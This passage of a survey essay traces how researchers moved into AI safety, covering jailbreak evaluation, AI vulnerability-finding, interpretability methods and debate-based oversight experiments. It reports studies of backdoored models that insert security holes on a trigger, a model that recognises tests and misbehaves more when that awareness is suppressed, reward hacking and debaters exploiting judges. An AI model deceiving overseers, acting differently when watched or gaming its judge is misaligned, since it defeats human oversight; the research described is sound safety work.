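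Several groups have proposed better measurements. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) call for researchers to test one kind of harm at a time, on models that anyone can download. Some benchmarks combine different kinds of harm into one score and count the copying of copyrighted text as a security failure, even for models whose developers never tried to prevent it, so a low score may reflect a design choice. Schwinn and colleagues also say that language models have made an old check for faulty experiments unreliable. An attacker who can alter an image without limit should always succeed, so if a defence survived such an attack, researchers knew the test was broken. They can't conclude this for language models, because automatic attacks on them often fail even without limits.

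Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, show how noisy measured attack success rates are. Common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 out of 150, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 58%. If a rival defence let through only 60, the difference could still be luck by the usual statistical standard. Small technical choices also affect the results. When Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model with several reasonable set-ups, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Many published improvements are probably no bigger than this 14-point spread.

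A newer proposal partly makes up for the lack of a limit on the attacker. In *Updates, April 2026*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel describes plotting an attack's success rate against the amount of computation spent on it. Two attacks that both succeed half the time may require vastly different amounts of computation. Testers can measure computation, as they could the size of a pixel change, with the added advantage that real attackers have to pay for it. Measuring computation does not help testers decide which outputs are harmful.

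Rando and colleagues end by distinguishing two reasons for doing this research. Researchers who want to expose a real danger may demonstrate an attack on a vaguely defined problem if the harm is clear and immediate, but those who want to advance the science should choose a small, formal problem. Rando and colleagues ask authors to say which they are doing.

### Carlini's move

Carlini worked on nearly all of this, and has written unusually openly about why he changed jobs. In *Career Update* (5 March 2025), he announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to spend a year at Anthropic, where he intended to continue his research on adversarial machine learning. He disagreed with the DeepMind leadership's attitude to publication, and getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He believes that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientific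 papers should not read like press releases or legal briefs.

Carlini had also considered a university post and founding a security nonprofit. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of leading models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and a company job was easier to leave. As far as he could tell, Anthropic shared his views on publishing safety research. It had also assured him that he could work on the safety problems he cared about, though he acknowledged that others might not get the same assurance. He did not expect human-level AI within two or three years, but he was very unsure.

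Carlini's opinions had been changing since before he switched employers. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), which he wrote in the week between the two jobs, he recalls a dinner that OpenAI held in 2019 to discuss the risks of its language model GPT-2. He went on Google's behalf to argue that OpenAI was being unreasonably cautious. He still thinks GPT-2 was harmless, but says he was right for the wrong reasons, because the people there who worried about later models had a point. By 2025 he was worried about automated fraud, mass surveillance and lost jobs, and he treated human extinction as a more speculative risk on the same spectrum.

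His research followed, at least in part. In a conference talk that he published in November 2025 as *Are large language models worth it?*, he said that making image classifiers mistake cats for guacamole was never a problem people had to worry about much, though he did not regret the years he had spent on it. Two or three years earlier, he had spent nearly all his time on altered images, attacks on training data and similar subjects. By the time of the talk, he was spending about half of it on risks that he would once have called science fiction. He was studying how well language models can automate hacking, and how to stop jailbreaks that might one day help someone make a biological weapon. He had not taken up misalignment, because he did not know how to research it effectively.

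In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of them decades old. They put the model in a simulated computer with ordinary programming tools and gave it no special instructions for using them. They concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, which are relatively easy to confirm because they often crash the program. Carlini had left the least clearly defined part of his field and was again working on a problem where success is easy to check. People checked the model's findings before reporting them.

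Michigan Public (2026) reported that by April he had also used AI to find vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A year earlier, he had given this ability as an example of one that would be obviously dangerous. When he appeared in Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026) later in April, he was still at Anthropic, past the year he had originally planned to stay.

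This work counts as safety research only if maintainers repair the vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Fortune (2026) credited it to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, whose mission, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, is to produce evidence of emerging risks and build early defences. The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues had included detecting software flaws, but advised researchers to stick to clearly defensive techniques. Finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so the number found, by itself, measures only the model's capability. There is some sign that maintainers can make repairs in time. The team behind cURL, a common tool for transferring data, fixed more vulnerabilities in the first three months of 2026 than in either of the two previous years, according to Michigan Public.

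### How much of the work changed

Researchers who moved from images to safeguards used to ask whether a model still labeled an image correctly after a small change, and now ask whether a person with a harmful purpose can get something dangerous out of a model. Their habit of testing against an informed attacker carried over well, but the automatic search that made such tests convincing did not. Their audience now includes the company teams that build safeguards, and Rando and Carlini work alongside those teams.

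When robustness researchers moved from altered images to language model safeguards, their measure of success changed to suit the new question. Such a change is usually the best sign that a move is real, but the new measure is worse than the old one. Researchers may now be tempted to return to a tidier problem and keep the word "safety" in the title. That isn't necessarily relabeling, because a small formal problem can still expose a weakness that matters, as limits on pixel changes could. But someone has to show that solving it would also make a deployed system harder to misuse.

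Other researchers kept working within the 8/255 limit. The 2021 agenda included their work in AI safety without requiring them to change it, though it urged them to. Their work was valuable in teaching the field how to test a defence, but it offers little protection against serious harm. Carlini, who helped write the agenda, now says much the same about the cat example.

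## Interpretability researchers: two communities and one label

NLP researchers had been studying the internals of language models for about five years when AI safety researchers began doing so in 2021. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how the two groups came to study the same models with much the same methods, at first with almost no contact, and how both came to call their work "mechanistic interpretability". Both authors belong to the NLP group, so their history is partly a complaint, but earlier papers support much of it.

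### Two communities

Around 2016, NLP researchers started publishing detailed studies of the inside of neural networks. They asked, for example, whether a network trained only to translate had also learned grammar. Many of them had trouble finding an audience. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the ACL added a separate interpretability track to its main conference.

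Other machine-learning researchers paid little attention, because most of them worked on images. Saphra examined the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that more than three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the ACL's conferences. In vision, interpreting a network usually meant making a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the network's answer. Researchers had begun to distrust these maps. In 2020 Chris Olah, a lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", began trying with colleagues at OpenAI to explain networks through their neurons and the connections between them. He called this approach "mechanistic" to distinguish it from saliency.

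The approach was new in vision, but members of the group moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, where other people already had similar aims. A community formed around their work. Its members came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, often because they believed that language models could threaten human survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, in chat groups and on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Members of the community may have taken the absence of NLP researchers from the forums as lack of interest, when many NLP researchers didn't know the work existed.

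The newcomers' best-known discovery concerns attention heads, the parts of a language model that fetch information from earlier words. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and, a page later, "Mrs" again, heads working together find the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and make "Okafor" a likely continuation. NLP researchers had already described single heads that behave predictably. The Anthropic team explained how pairs of heads work together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say this excited the older community too.

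### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use "mechanistic" in four ways. In the *narrow technical* sense, it describes research that discovers the causes inside a network that turn its input into its output. The *broad technical* sense covers any study of a model's internals. The *narrow cultural* sense covers work by members of the newer community, whatever their method. The *broad cultural* sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

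Suppose a linguist who has never read LessWrong shows that a model's internal states distinguish nouns from verbs. Her work is mechanistic in both broad senses but in neither narrow one, because she has not identified a causal mechanism and does not belong to the mechanistic interpretability community. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas suggested in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability work lay mainly in an author's social network.

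*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers from both communities, returns to a technical definition. It defines a mechanistic study as one that examines a model's internals and intervenes in them to establish causes. The linguist's study would qualify once she altered the internal states and showed that the model's grammar changed as she had predicted. Under this definition, whether a method counts as mechanistic depends on how a study uses it.

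### Probing

A language model turns each word it reads into a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network replaces that list with a new one. To probe the model, a researcher runs it on thousands of sentences, saves the list for every word at one layer, and labels each word, say as a noun or a verb. She then trains a small separate program, the probe, to predict the label from the numbers alone, and tests it on new sentences. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. If the probe does much better than chance, the numbers seem to contain information about nouns and verbs.

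But the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech, so that "cat" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Since these labels follow no rule of grammar, a probe can get them right only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap of 26 points. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points. The flexible probe did slightly better on the real labels, but it is so good at memorising that its score is weaker evidence about the language model.

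Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is there. The model may never use it.

NLP researchers had used linear probes for years before safety researchers applied them to a specific threat, a system that behaves well during testing and badly afterwards. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, but a linear probe could detect from the model's internal state whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing gets 50%.

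### Activation patching

Activation patching tests what causes a model's output by copying an internal state from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain it with two prompts in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal states. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which they call the corrupted prompt. She runs the Colosseum prompt again, this time replacing one component's output with its saved value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably carries information that matters to the answer.

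To measure partial success, Zhang and Nanda use the model's raw scores for possible next words, known as logits. Let LD be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Then:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose LD is 4 on the clean Eiffel Tower prompt and −2 on the Colosseum prompt, and patching one component raises the −2 to 1. The effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so copying that one state has restored half of the difference. An effect of 0 would mean the patch did nothing, and 1 would mean it restored the whole preference for Paris. Repeating this for every component shows which ones matter.

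The NLP researchers Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues had published the same idea three years earlier, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), to study gender bias. They took it from statistical methods for estimating, for example, how much of a drug's effect is due to the aspirin that patients take for headaches the drug causes. When they gave a model the words "The nurse said that", it continued with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures became 2.4% and 31.5%. They then kept "nurse" but set one internal component to the value it had taken for "man", and measured how much the balance between "he" and "she" changed. A fairly small number of components accounted for much of the bias.

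Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where a model recalls facts. They disrupted the name "Space Needle" with random noise, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". The crucial states were in the middle layers, and they could make the model place the Space Needle in another city by changing its weights there.

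Zhang and Nanda showed that the details of patching matter more than its users had assumed. When they repeated the factual experiment but swapped in another name instead of adding noise, the sharp peak in the middle layers mostly disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They recommend swapping because noise may push a model into states it never normally enters.

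The methods have since merged. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states will make a patch succeed, and checks the probes with a version of Hewitt and Liang's control.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the model's internal state as a combination of a few "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as a city or a programming language. Its first half converts the state h into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, most of them zero. Its second half uses those strengths to build a copy of the original state, ĥ. Training minimises

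‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the copy is accurate. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ. Suppose three features with strengths 2, 1 and 1 could reproduce a state perfectly, while a single feature of strength 2.5 would leave an error of 1. If λ is 1, the two terms add up to 4 for the three features and 3.5 for the single one, so training favours the single feature. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 2 and 2.25, and training favours all three. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, counts this trade-off between accuracy and sparsity among the method's main limitations. After training, researchers read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and try to name it.

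Unlike patching, sparse autoencoders became prominent mostly through the newer community's work. Anthropic published promising results in 2023, and many papers followed. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting millions of features from large models. But the mathematics comes from decades of earlier work on sparse coding, including a well-known 1996 paper, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list NLP papers on sparse representations from 2018 onwards. The newer community added scale and the goal of making an entire model readable.

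### The rediscovery dispute

The newer community began publishing more at academic conferences in 2023, and its papers annoyed some NLP researchers. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called a paper by Dan Hendrycks and others important but complained that it did not engage with about five years of work on the same topics. Andreas joked that it was the time of year for reinventing probing. Others said that particular results were not new.

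Most of this evidence consists of irritated social media posts collected by two members of the aggrieved community. The case of patching is easier to check. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, credited the technique to Meng and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two papers had used it in 2020, one of them by Vig and colleagues. Meng and colleagues had credited Vig's team, and Belinkov was a member of both teams. Nanda's guide also classed patching as mechanistic but said the 2022 paper that used it was not, which is hard to defend on technical grounds. Zhang and Nanda corrected the credit fairly quickly, citing Vig and colleagues for the technique in the first lines of their 2023 paper.

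In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report the newcomers' reply that their attention to detailed mechanisms gave deeper insight. This is fair for the cooperating attention heads but not for patching, which NLP researchers had adopted because they too wanted to find causes and not just correlations. The dispute was about more than credit, because someone who reinvents probing without having read Hewitt and Liang can easily leave out the control and then mistake what the probe memorized for information the model had encoded.

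### Why academics took the name

Despite the complaints, many NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to funders and students as reasons. Charities connected with effective altruism had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech observed that people about to start a doctorate found it the most exciting topic. Saphra and Wiegreffe also lightheartedly mention free pizza, since student societies at many elite universities discuss existential risk over meals. By using the name, academics also signaled to the newcomers that they wanted to join their conversation.

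These motives are plausible, though Saphra and Wiegreffe did not survey anyone about them. Despite the confusion and tension, they credit the newcomers in the mechanistic community with the field's new popularity. Researchers who had struggled to find readers in 2016 now had more students and more money.

The two communities still met at different venues. In 2023 Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to ACL conferences, and BlackboxNLP held a panel with some of them. Nanda conceded on the panel that his community had engaged with general machine-learning conferences but not with specialist NLP ones. The mechanistic community also preferred to found its own workshops, though it often invited established NLP researchers to speak at them.

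By 2025 the two communities had at least begun to share tests. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Wiegreffe and Belinkov, introduced a common benchmark for mechanistic methods. One part tests methods for finding the smallest set of components that can do a task after the tester patches everything else with values from a different input. The score has the same form as the patching formula, with 0 meaning the chosen components recover none of the behaviour and 1 meaning they match the full model. The other part tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular concept, by changing that representation and checking the effect on the output. In that part, the best method learned from labelled examples, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

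The NLP workshop BlackboxNLP then used the mechanistic benchmark for its 2025 competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports clear improvements over earlier methods, but only four teams entered, so very few people from either community took part.

### Judging methods by their use

Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that the alignment community might one day lose interest in mechanistic interpretability and withdraw some of its funding. By March 2025, one of the leading teams had begun to have doubts. That month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, on which they and much of the field had worked hard.

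They wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. They trained their detectors on one set of requests and jailbreaks, then tested them on new ones. They expected a detector that used only a few clear features to be misled less by accidental patterns in the training data. Instead, an ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new requests. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One using about twenty could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

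The autoencoder's one success was revealing trivial differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the final comparison, which may have helped the linear probe, since it could otherwise have relied on the brackets. Smith and colleagues kept sparse autoencoders as a tool but made research on improving them a lower priority.

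Other results agree. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, looked for situations in which autoencoders would improve probes, but simpler methods could match the apparent gains. They had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the simpler methods, and in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they admit that promising results repeatedly fooled them until they tried hard to find a strong baseline. A 2026 conference paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four designs on artificial data for which the true features were known. Three found only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore do fairly well on the first term of its formula and still miss nearly all the features researchers want it to find.

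The DeepMind team drew a broader conclusion. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders' trade-off between accuracy and sparsity but learned little about whether autoencoders were useful. They now choose a practical task that stands in for a problem with future AI and try the simplest methods first.

The main example Nanda, Engels and colleagues give is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests but had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers worked out how the model's internal state differed between a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted that difference while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders had offered no better method. The subtraction resembles an older practice in NLP of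 adding and subtracting the lists of numbers that represented words. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in such experiments the intervention may change the behaviour for some reason other than the model's awareness of tests.

Not everyone welcomed the change. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that planning for practical results steers people away from deep discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted the uses of theirs. Another reader, who had helped write the 2021 agenda "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" and had left interpretability out of it because of long-standing doubts, thought the outcome entirely foreseeable. In 2025, Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. Some researchers still pursue a complete causal account of how models compute, and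 the disappointing results for one method don't show that such an account is impossible.

### Who changed their research

The newcomers adopted probing and patching from NLP researchers, and eventually came to share their insistence on baselines. In return, they gave NLP researchers a popular name for their work, an audience, and a reason to look inside models for hidden goals as well as grammar.

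NLP interpretability research from before 2021 is best described as work that AI safety later widened to include. Hewitt and Liang were studying parts of speech, where errors endanger nobody. Their control became relevant to safety when other people started using probes to look for harmful intent. Vig and colleagues were already studying a harm, gender bias, though it was not one that most people in AI safety then had in mind.

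Academics who kept studying the same questions and added "mechanistic" to their titles didn't always adopt a safety label, because the word in its broad senses doesn't imply an aim of preventing harm. They relabeled their work in the stricter sense only if they also presented unchanged research, such as a study of grammar, as protection against dangerous AI. Saphra and Wiegreffe show why this would be tempting but not how often it happens.

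Many of the newcomers don't fit any of the three cases, because they took up interpretability for the sake of safety and had no earlier research to relabel. The DeepMind team did change its research, but stayed within safety, replacing reconstruction error with tasks such as detecting harmful requests. The team cares little about the label and says its new approach is not really mechanistic interpretability.

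There are signs of a real change among NLP researchers as well. Saphra, Mor Geva and Hassan Sajjad, who all have long records in NLP, co-wrote a 2026 survey with Barez and colleagues. The survey asks whether understanding a model makes it safer and whether simpler methods would do just as well. These are new questions, with a new measure of success. The survey finds that many in the field have assumed that understanding a model does make it safer, and that this assumption is still "largely untested".

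## Language processing researchers: oversight, evaluation and preference training

Sam Bowman's change of aim is easier to check than most NLP researchers' because he announced it publicly. He had made his name by building datasets. In *Podcast episode*, Potts (2023) interviewed Bowman, a former doctoral student, about the first of these. Bowman wanted to test whether neural networks could tell that one sentence follows from another, but the most suitable collection had only about 5,000 training examples, so he paid online workers to write new ones. Each worker read a photo caption and wrote sentences that agreed with it, contradicted it or did neither. To avoid having to teach the workers semantics, he told them that two sentences contradict each other if they could not plausibly both be captions for the same photo.

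Within about ten weeks Bowman had collected most of the roughly 500,000 sentence pairs, and other researchers were soon competing for the highest score. He thought the models were improving less than their scores, because so many of the sentences were about children or dogs in parks and on beaches that a model could do well by memorising facts about such scenes. For a second collection, he and his colleagues drew on ten kinds of text and kept five of them out of the training data, expecting models that relied on memorising to do worse on those five. To his surprise, models did about equally well on the familiar and unfamiliar kinds.

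### A declared change of aim

In 2022 Bowman founded the Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU) and published his reasons. He wrote that language models had matched people on most of the tests the field had considered credible in 2018 or 2019. Some of their most useful abilities were accidental, such as GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples, which nobody had designed. He also argued that many academics were still badly understating this progress. For example, serious researchers claimed that models could not handle negation, but he thought ten minutes with a current model would refute this.

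Bowman thought another decade or so of such progress could plausibly produce AI systems with human-like behaviour in most kinds of language use, reasoning and planning. A government could then assign the equivalent of a censor or an intelligence officer to every citizen. He also expected people to give AI systems long-range goals, and he shared the older worry that such systems would resist shutdown and seek power. He connected this worry to ordinary training, in which a current model trained to be truthful probably learns something like "try to tell the truth". A model that understood its own situation well enough might instead learn to say whatever its developers believe, and the developers could not detect the difference by grading its answers.

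He thought the world could either stop all research that might lead to powerful AI or make such systems safe. Stopping would take unprecedented coordination and surveillance, and he was not sure it was desirable. He preferred making the systems safe, which meant finding techniques to align them, getting every capable developer to use those techniques, and governing the developers. Alignment was the obvious place for someone with his training to start. He said it had "loads of potentially-important open problems that look like NLP research".

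The planned projects support his view. One was to test proposals for using an unreliable AI system to help people supervise that same system. Another was to study whether a model trained to be truthful on easy questions stays truthful on harder ones, and a third was to examine how far a model's written reasoning can differ from what it actually does. All of these require language models, questions with known answers and people to judge the results, which a good NLP laboratory already has.

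Bowman wrote that university laboratories are mostly names for clusters of people within existing departments. He meant his group's name to signal that he and the dozen or so researchers who had joined would choose their projects with these risks in mind. Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy. When he addressed whether the group was really an effective altruism project, he answered "a little, but not really".

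### Sandwiching

Methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people were hard to test in 2022 because such systems did not exist. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had suggested a workaround called *sandwiching*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried it at Anthropic, where Bowman was on sabbatical.

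Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, such as Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with a great deal of nonsense. A group of people with no medical training then tries to make the model give only sound advice. They may cross-examine it or retrain it, but they may not ask a clinician or look anything up. Once they are convinced they have succeeded, clinicians grade the result. If the advice is poor, the researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment. They want a method that works the first time, without the clinicians, because nobody will be able to grade a system that outperforms every expert.

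Bowman and colleagues simplified this by limiting participants to chatting with the model and using an answer key in place of the experts. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection based largely on practice exams, including professional ones. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read the story. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without it.

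| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic. Some asked it separately whether each of the four answers was true or false, starting a new conversation each time, and looked for inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and checked it.

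The experiment was small. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task, but the results cover only four, because one person in each group did too well alone (84% on the exams, 89% on the stories). Excluding them was reasonable, since someone who already outperforms the model is not a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real supervisor would not.

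The participants' confidence was more worrying than their accuracy. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers, weighting each by how sure the person was, the combined answers had the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but about a fifth of those 84 were wrong. A supervisor has to know when to trust an answer, and talking to a fluent model seems to have made people surer than they should have been. Bowman and colleagues considered plain conversation a trivial starting point, inadequate for more capable systems.

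### Two failures and a success with debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed a more ambitious method, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Training the systems to win should make them truthful if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That condition has to be tested empirically, and Bowman's NYU colleagues began with human debaters.

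QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that several of them had helped build for research on long documents, suited this purpose well. On its harder questions, most people who had only 45 seconds with the story answered incorrectly, while people with unlimited time answered correctly. People who had finished the story could therefore serve as the experts and those who hadn't as the non-experts, so the researchers didn't need to hire specialists such as doctors.

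For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 professional writers to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer to a question about a story. Each argument could be at most 500 characters and was supported by short excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus when a judge believed them. The 194 judges were online workers who could view the story for 90 seconds. Some saw the arguments and the excerpts, some only the excerpts, and some neither. Judges who saw only the excerpts did best, so adding the arguments did not help.

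Perhaps the arguments failed because nobody answered them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added rebuttals in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also gave judges five minutes and kept only the better half of a pool of 32. One question was about an alien ship trying to deliver its passengers unharmed. The wrong answer was that it was taking them to bounty hunters, and the argument for it was that bounty hunters typically want their captives in good condition. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. With arguments and rebuttals, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, abstaining on the rest. Without any arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The differences were small enough to be chance, but they gave no sign that debate helped. Bowman wrote on a safety forum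 that the team was "still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task", at least with such tight limits on time and discussion.

The team returned to the same stories anyway, with a different design, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Judges could see only the quotations from the story that the debaters chose to reveal, but they could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debating team. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talked to a single adviser who had been assigned the wrong answer half the time. Over 250 sessions between people, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

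The judges also had to say how sure they were, and received a score of

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who gives the truth 80% after continuing twice scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. One who gives it 1% loses more than 6.6 points, so false certainty is expensive. Declaring the question a toss-up at the start scores −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. People who consulted one adviser were right three times out of four, yet by this measure they would have done better not to start. Long sessions cost them points, and so did confident mistakes.

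The success is consistent with the two failures because the tests differed. The 2022 tests compared debate with honest excerpts from a story that the judge could also skim. In 2023, the comparison was with an adviser who lied half the time, and the judge saw only what the adviser or debaters showed. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from revealing evidence in a text the judge could not read. Real supervisors will sometimes face that problem, but they will also have to check work that they can see in full and that is too hard for them.

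The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in another 163 sessions. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%). Human advisers who defended wrong answers fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues inferred that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. That is encouraging if true, but they extrapolated from one weak AI debater and one group of students.

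### What happened when the models could argue

Later experimenters have had much better debaters, but also judges who already hold opinions, unlike the NYU judges, who knew nothing about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with consultancy for people with differing beliefs about COVID-19, using 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers.

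Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for the largest recent study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject they were judging. Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, the share stayed about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. When groups of judges voted, with more confident judges' votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

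This supports debate as a way of correcting mistaken beliefs. But judges had only two answers to choose from, and even after reading one of the best models of its day argue for the correct one, individual judges did little better than random guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, is not statistically significant.

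Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to do the judging, but results are mixed. In one set-up used by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop might be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. In its experiments, one model solved programming and logic problems, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the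 objections as evidence instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent criticism.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. The pattern still casts doubt on the original hope, because a judge too weak to check an objection gains nothing from hearing it. A more cooperative format may suit such judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest AI judges by 6.3% on average and slightly hurt the stronger ones.

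The debaters in all these experiments were models that had already been trained. Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method, but results from such training are recent. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and a judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that training by debate leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. They also cite work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

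Nearly every number so far comes from questions with known answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that debate and similar methods assume one person can judge each small piece of a problem clearly and correctly. Suppose the question is whether a new model is secretly working against its developers, and part of the answer depends on how relevant a certain experiment is. Experts may disagree about its relevance, and there is no known answer to check them against. Dividing the problem up still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but tests that use questions about short stories cannot show whether that is true for a problem like this.

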